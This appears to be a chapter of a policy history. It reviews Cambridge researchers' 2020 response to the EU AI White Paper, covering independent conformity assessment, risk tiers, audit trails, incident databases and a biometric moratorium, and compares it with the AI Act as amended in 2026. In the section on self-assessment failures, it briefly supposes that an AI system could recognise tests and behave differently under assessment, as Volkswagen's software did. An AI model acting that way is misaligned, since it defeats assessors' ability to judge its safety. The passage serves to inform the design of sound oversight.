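The UN has not set up an AI research organisation of the kind proposed in 2019, though researchers have continued to discuss the idea. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that Matthijs Maas later co-wrote, sorts proposals for new international bodies into seven models, one of which is joint international research.

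Belfield (2025), another author of the 2019 paper, has since proposed a different kind of joint project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would be a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies, to develop the most advanced AI. He also proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national rules that depend on how much compute a developer uses. None of the three institutions in the 2019 paper had such a monitoring role. An alliance would be easier to assemble than a UN-wide research body, but it could sharpen competition with the countries left outside, which the 2019 proposal was meant to reduce.

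## The response to the European Commission's White Paper, 2020

In 2020, two years after the Lords committee decided that it was too early for a law on AI, the European Commission proposed one in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The White Paper set out binding rules for uses that could do serious harm and left other uses under existing law, with an optional quality label for companies that met a higher standard. It did not cover military AI. The Commission took comments until 14 June 2020, and CSER published the response by Belfield and colleagues the next day.

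### Which uses would count as high-risk

Under the White Paper, an AI application would normally count as high-risk only if it met two criteria. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The particular use also had to be likely to create significant risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments is used in a risky sector, but a fault in it will rarely hurt anyone, so the new rules would not apply. Software that chooses a patient's treatment would probably meet both criteria.

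The Commission would treat some uses, which it called "exceptional instances", as high-risk in any sector. These included AI for recruitment and for decisions affecting workers' rights. They also included remote biometric identification, in which a system compares the faces or other physical features of many people in a public place with a database. An automatic passport gate would not count as remote identification, because it only checks that a traveller matches one passport.

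High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. Before going on the market, each system would need a conformity assessment, which could include an inspection of its algorithms and training data. Systems that kept learning might need repeated assessments, and national authorities would monitor products after their release.

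The Commission was vaguer about who would do the assessing. It said that independent assessment would increase trust, but it said only that the work "could be entrusted to notified bodies", organisations that a member state approves to check products. It also wanted to use existing EU product checks where possible, under some of which manufacturers assess their own goods. Belfield and colleagues nevertheless treated independent testing centres as part of the plan. Their main recommendation was to keep the plan and "not water it down".

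### The objections to self-assessment

Belfield and colleagues compared AI with other kinds of engineering. A company has to meet strict requirements before it builds a bridge, so they saw no sense in holding a self-driving car that crosses the bridge to weaker requirements or none. They gave three reasons why companies should not judge their own compliance.

The researchers' first reason for outside assessment was fairness to small companies, which would be at a disadvantage if each had to build its own assessment system. This is their weakest argument, because outside assessments also take time and money, which large companies can spare more easily. It works only if the testing centres give small companies advice as well as a verdict, which the researchers recommended.

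They also said developers are often not experts in the risks their systems pose. People who write software to rank job applicants may know little about discrimination, for example, whereas a centre that tests many such systems can build up that knowledge. This argument is more convincing, provided the centres can find people who know how to test AI.

Finally, they pointed to past failures of self-assessment at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own staff do part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, had passed official emissions tests, because their software recognised the tests and reduced emissions only while they were running. An AI system could also behave differently under assessment, so independent assessors would need tests that are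 hard for it to recognise.

### What the researchers would have added

The White Paper divided applications into high-risk and all others. Belfield and colleagues suggested several tiers of risk, like those that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed and that EU law already used for medical devices. Regulators could then match the rules more closely to the risk.

They also wanted the risk classification to take into account the number of people affected. A system that recommends posts on a social network may do little damage with a few thousand users, but with tens of millions it could spread disinformation through a whole society. The Commission's criteria might miss this, because the harm to each user may be small. Counting users would also help small companies with few customers. But it would be awkward for regulators, because a service they had classed as low-risk might gain millions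 of users within months.

Several ideas about records came from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin wrote with Miles Brundage and many others. They looked for ways AI developers could support their safety claims with evidence that outsiders could check. One was to record how much compute a developer used to build and test a system. If a company has far more computing power than it reports using on a project, an auditor has reason to ask whether it left out some of the work. Another was an audit trail, a log of each step from defining the problem to running the finished system, like an airliner's flight recorder.

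Developers would also record incidents, including bugs and unexpected behaviour that had not hurt anyone. They could share these anonymously in a database, so that other companies and the testing centres could learn about common faults.

The researchers wanted the requirements to cover suppliers of multi-purpose components. A company that sells a medical chatbot may have bought the underlying language system from someone else. If so, it can't easily inspect that system or repair a dangerous fault in it. Belfield and colleagues expected this problem to grow, because AI components were becoming more general and developers were combining them into larger systems.

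The researchers also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it. The better a system performs on average, the less prepared its operator may be for a rare mistake. The operator then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little chance to prevent it. The researchers suggested making operators review a random sample of outputs, and limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions it was designed for.

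The response opposed a "grandfather clause", which would exempt systems already in use when the law took effect, because a system's age has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. It also said that even trials of new systems in high-risk areas should involve the testing centre, because trials can hurt people too.

The response called for a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public spaces until the EU had specific rules. It cited earlier pauses in genetic engineering and in experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and noted that companies including IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were reconsidering the technology. The scientific examples are only partly comparable, because in genetic engineering a fairly small group of researchers agreed to pause their own experiments, whereas a biometric moratorium would have had to bind police forces and private companies across the EU.

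### A social-security decision

Belfield and colleagues thought that human control of an AI system should help decide whether the system passed its assessment, but not whether it needed one. Suppose an AI system recommends rejecting a social security claim, and an official then signs the letter to the claimant. Social security was on the Commission's list of sectors, and the decision affects the claimant's legal rights, so the system would be high-risk, and the agency could not avoid the rules by pointing out that an official has the final say.

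Before the agency used the system, an independent centre would examine it. Assessors might find that the training data included few people with irregular earnings and the system often misjudged their claims. They could also look at the audit trail and the record of compute. If the developer had built the system on another company's language model, that company would also have to meet the requirements.

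The European Commission had used a nearly identical case as an example of human oversight, saying that only a human might be allowed to reject a claim. But an official who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations may stop reading the files. Under the researchers' proposals, the software could select some claims at random and prompt the official to review them properly. It could also make no recommendation on claims outside the range its developer had defined as safe.

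The Commission wanted people to know when they were dealing with an AI system instead of a human. Belfield and colleagues argued that people should also be told when AI plays a substantive role behind the scenes, and gave social-security decisions as an example. Without that information, a claimant who deals only with a human would have little reason to ask whether the software had made a mistake. Under their proposals, the developer would record any such mistake as an incident, and a system that the agency had installed years before the law would still have to pass assessment.

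### The other replies and the case against outside assessors

The Commission received over 1,200 replies. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to current law could fill the gaps, and only 3% found current law sufficient. On the scope of new rules, 42.5% would have limited compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, as the Cambridge researchers would have done at first, while 30.6% doubted that limit. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure European public opinion.

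Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replied separately. Its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also supported independent assessment, attention to the number of users and a database of incidents. The two groups had worked together and both drew on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

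GovAI made an important criticism that the Cambridge response did not. The Commission's criteria covered risks that were "likely to arise", but the worst accidents are usually unlikely. An AI system in a nuclear power plant might fall outside the criteria because it almost never fails, even though a single failure could be catastrophic. GovAI therefore wanted the Commission to define risk by the probability and severity of harm. It also asked how the sector test would treat a personal assistant or a cybersecurity program that worked across many sectors.

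GovAI was a little more flexible on self-assessment, saying in a footnote that companies might assess some systems themselves if the law had more tiers of risk. Belfield and colleagues had asked for more tiers but rejected self-assessment for high-risk uses. The two positions are compatible only if systems in the lower tiers would do limited harm when a developer assesses them wrongly.

The main argument against compulsory outside assessment was that too few people could do it well. When the Commission proposed its law in April 2021, it said expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and it preferred internal checks followed by strong enforcement. It also reported that more than half of the respondents to the consultation, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment with later enforcement.

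GovAI's own evidence supports part of this argument. It quoted researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, who had found that methods of testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring its safety. If so, an outside certificate could give false reassurance while delaying useful products. But a developer's own certificate would have the same weakness and add a conflict of interest. A shortage of assessors is a good reason to introduce outside checks gradually, starting with the most dangerous uses. Leaving them out altogether would prolong the shortage, because few people will train for work that nobody requires.

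### The recommendations and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act began as the April 2021 proposal and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were due to start later. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| Recommendation in 2020 | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | AI Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of high-risk systems | Self-assessment for most uses outside regulated products | Largely the same |
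| Several tiers of risk | Banned, high-risk, transparency-only and other uses | The same, plus rules for general-purpose models |
| Attention to the number of people affected | A factor when the Commission extends the high-risk list | The same, plus extra duties for the most powerful models |
| Records of compute | Part of the technical documentation | The same, plus a compute threshold for general-purpose models |
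| Records of incidents | Developers report serious incidents to authorities | The same; no duty to share minor ones |
| Audit trails | Automatic logs and technical documentation | The same |
| Duties on suppliers of multi-purpose components | No general duty | Written agreements with suppliers, and duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| Safeguards against automation bias | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | Much the same |
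| Telling people when AI helps to decide about them | Mainly when they interact with an AI system directly | Required for the listed high-risk uses |
| No exemption for systems already in use | Exempt unless their design or purpose changes significantly | Exempt unless their design changes significantly; public-sector systems have until August 2030 |
| Moratorium on remote biometric identification in public | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions |

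The EU did not follow the recommendation that mattered most to the researchers. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems in seven of them, which include employment, education, public benefits and policing. The eighth is biometrics, where a developer must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the existing checks for those products. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

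Developers also make the first judgment about whether the high-risk rules apply to their systems. A system in a listed area is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Belfield and colleagues had warned against leaving such decisions to developers.

Older systems get the exemption that the researchers opposed. Under the European Union's amendment, a developer that has lawfully sold a single unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without a new assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The postponement widens this exemption by giving developers longer to get a first unit onto the market. The rules for the eight listed areas will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national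 authorities and assessment systems. Those delays lend some support to the worry about capacity, since Europe was not ready even for a law that relied mostly on self-assessment.

The final law came much closer than the 2021 proposal to the researchers' advice on multi-purpose components. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Under Article 111 of the Act, developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Act thus uses compute to determine which models face stricter rules, whereas the researchers wanted records of compute that would help an auditor notice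 hidden work.

The AI Act's rules on incidents are narrower than the researchers wanted. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The authorities may therefore never hear about a dangerous fault that somebody notices in time, although other developers could learn just as much from it. The Act does define risk as a combination of probability and severity, as GovAI had asked, but GovAI had taken that definition from an existing EU document.

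The EU never introduced the interim moratorium on biometric identification. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. The Act classes identification from recorded footage as high-risk but allows it. The ban is narrower than the moratorium the researchers wanted until specific rules existed, but it has no end date.

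The social-security system would almost certainly be high-risk under the Act. The exemption for preparatory work would not normally apply, because it does not cover profiling, and an automatic evaluation of someone's finances would normally count as profiling. The developer would carry out its own assessment of the system, and the agency would have to tell the claimant that it had used AI. These duties begin in December 2027. If the system was already in use by then and its design stayed the same, the developer and the agency would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
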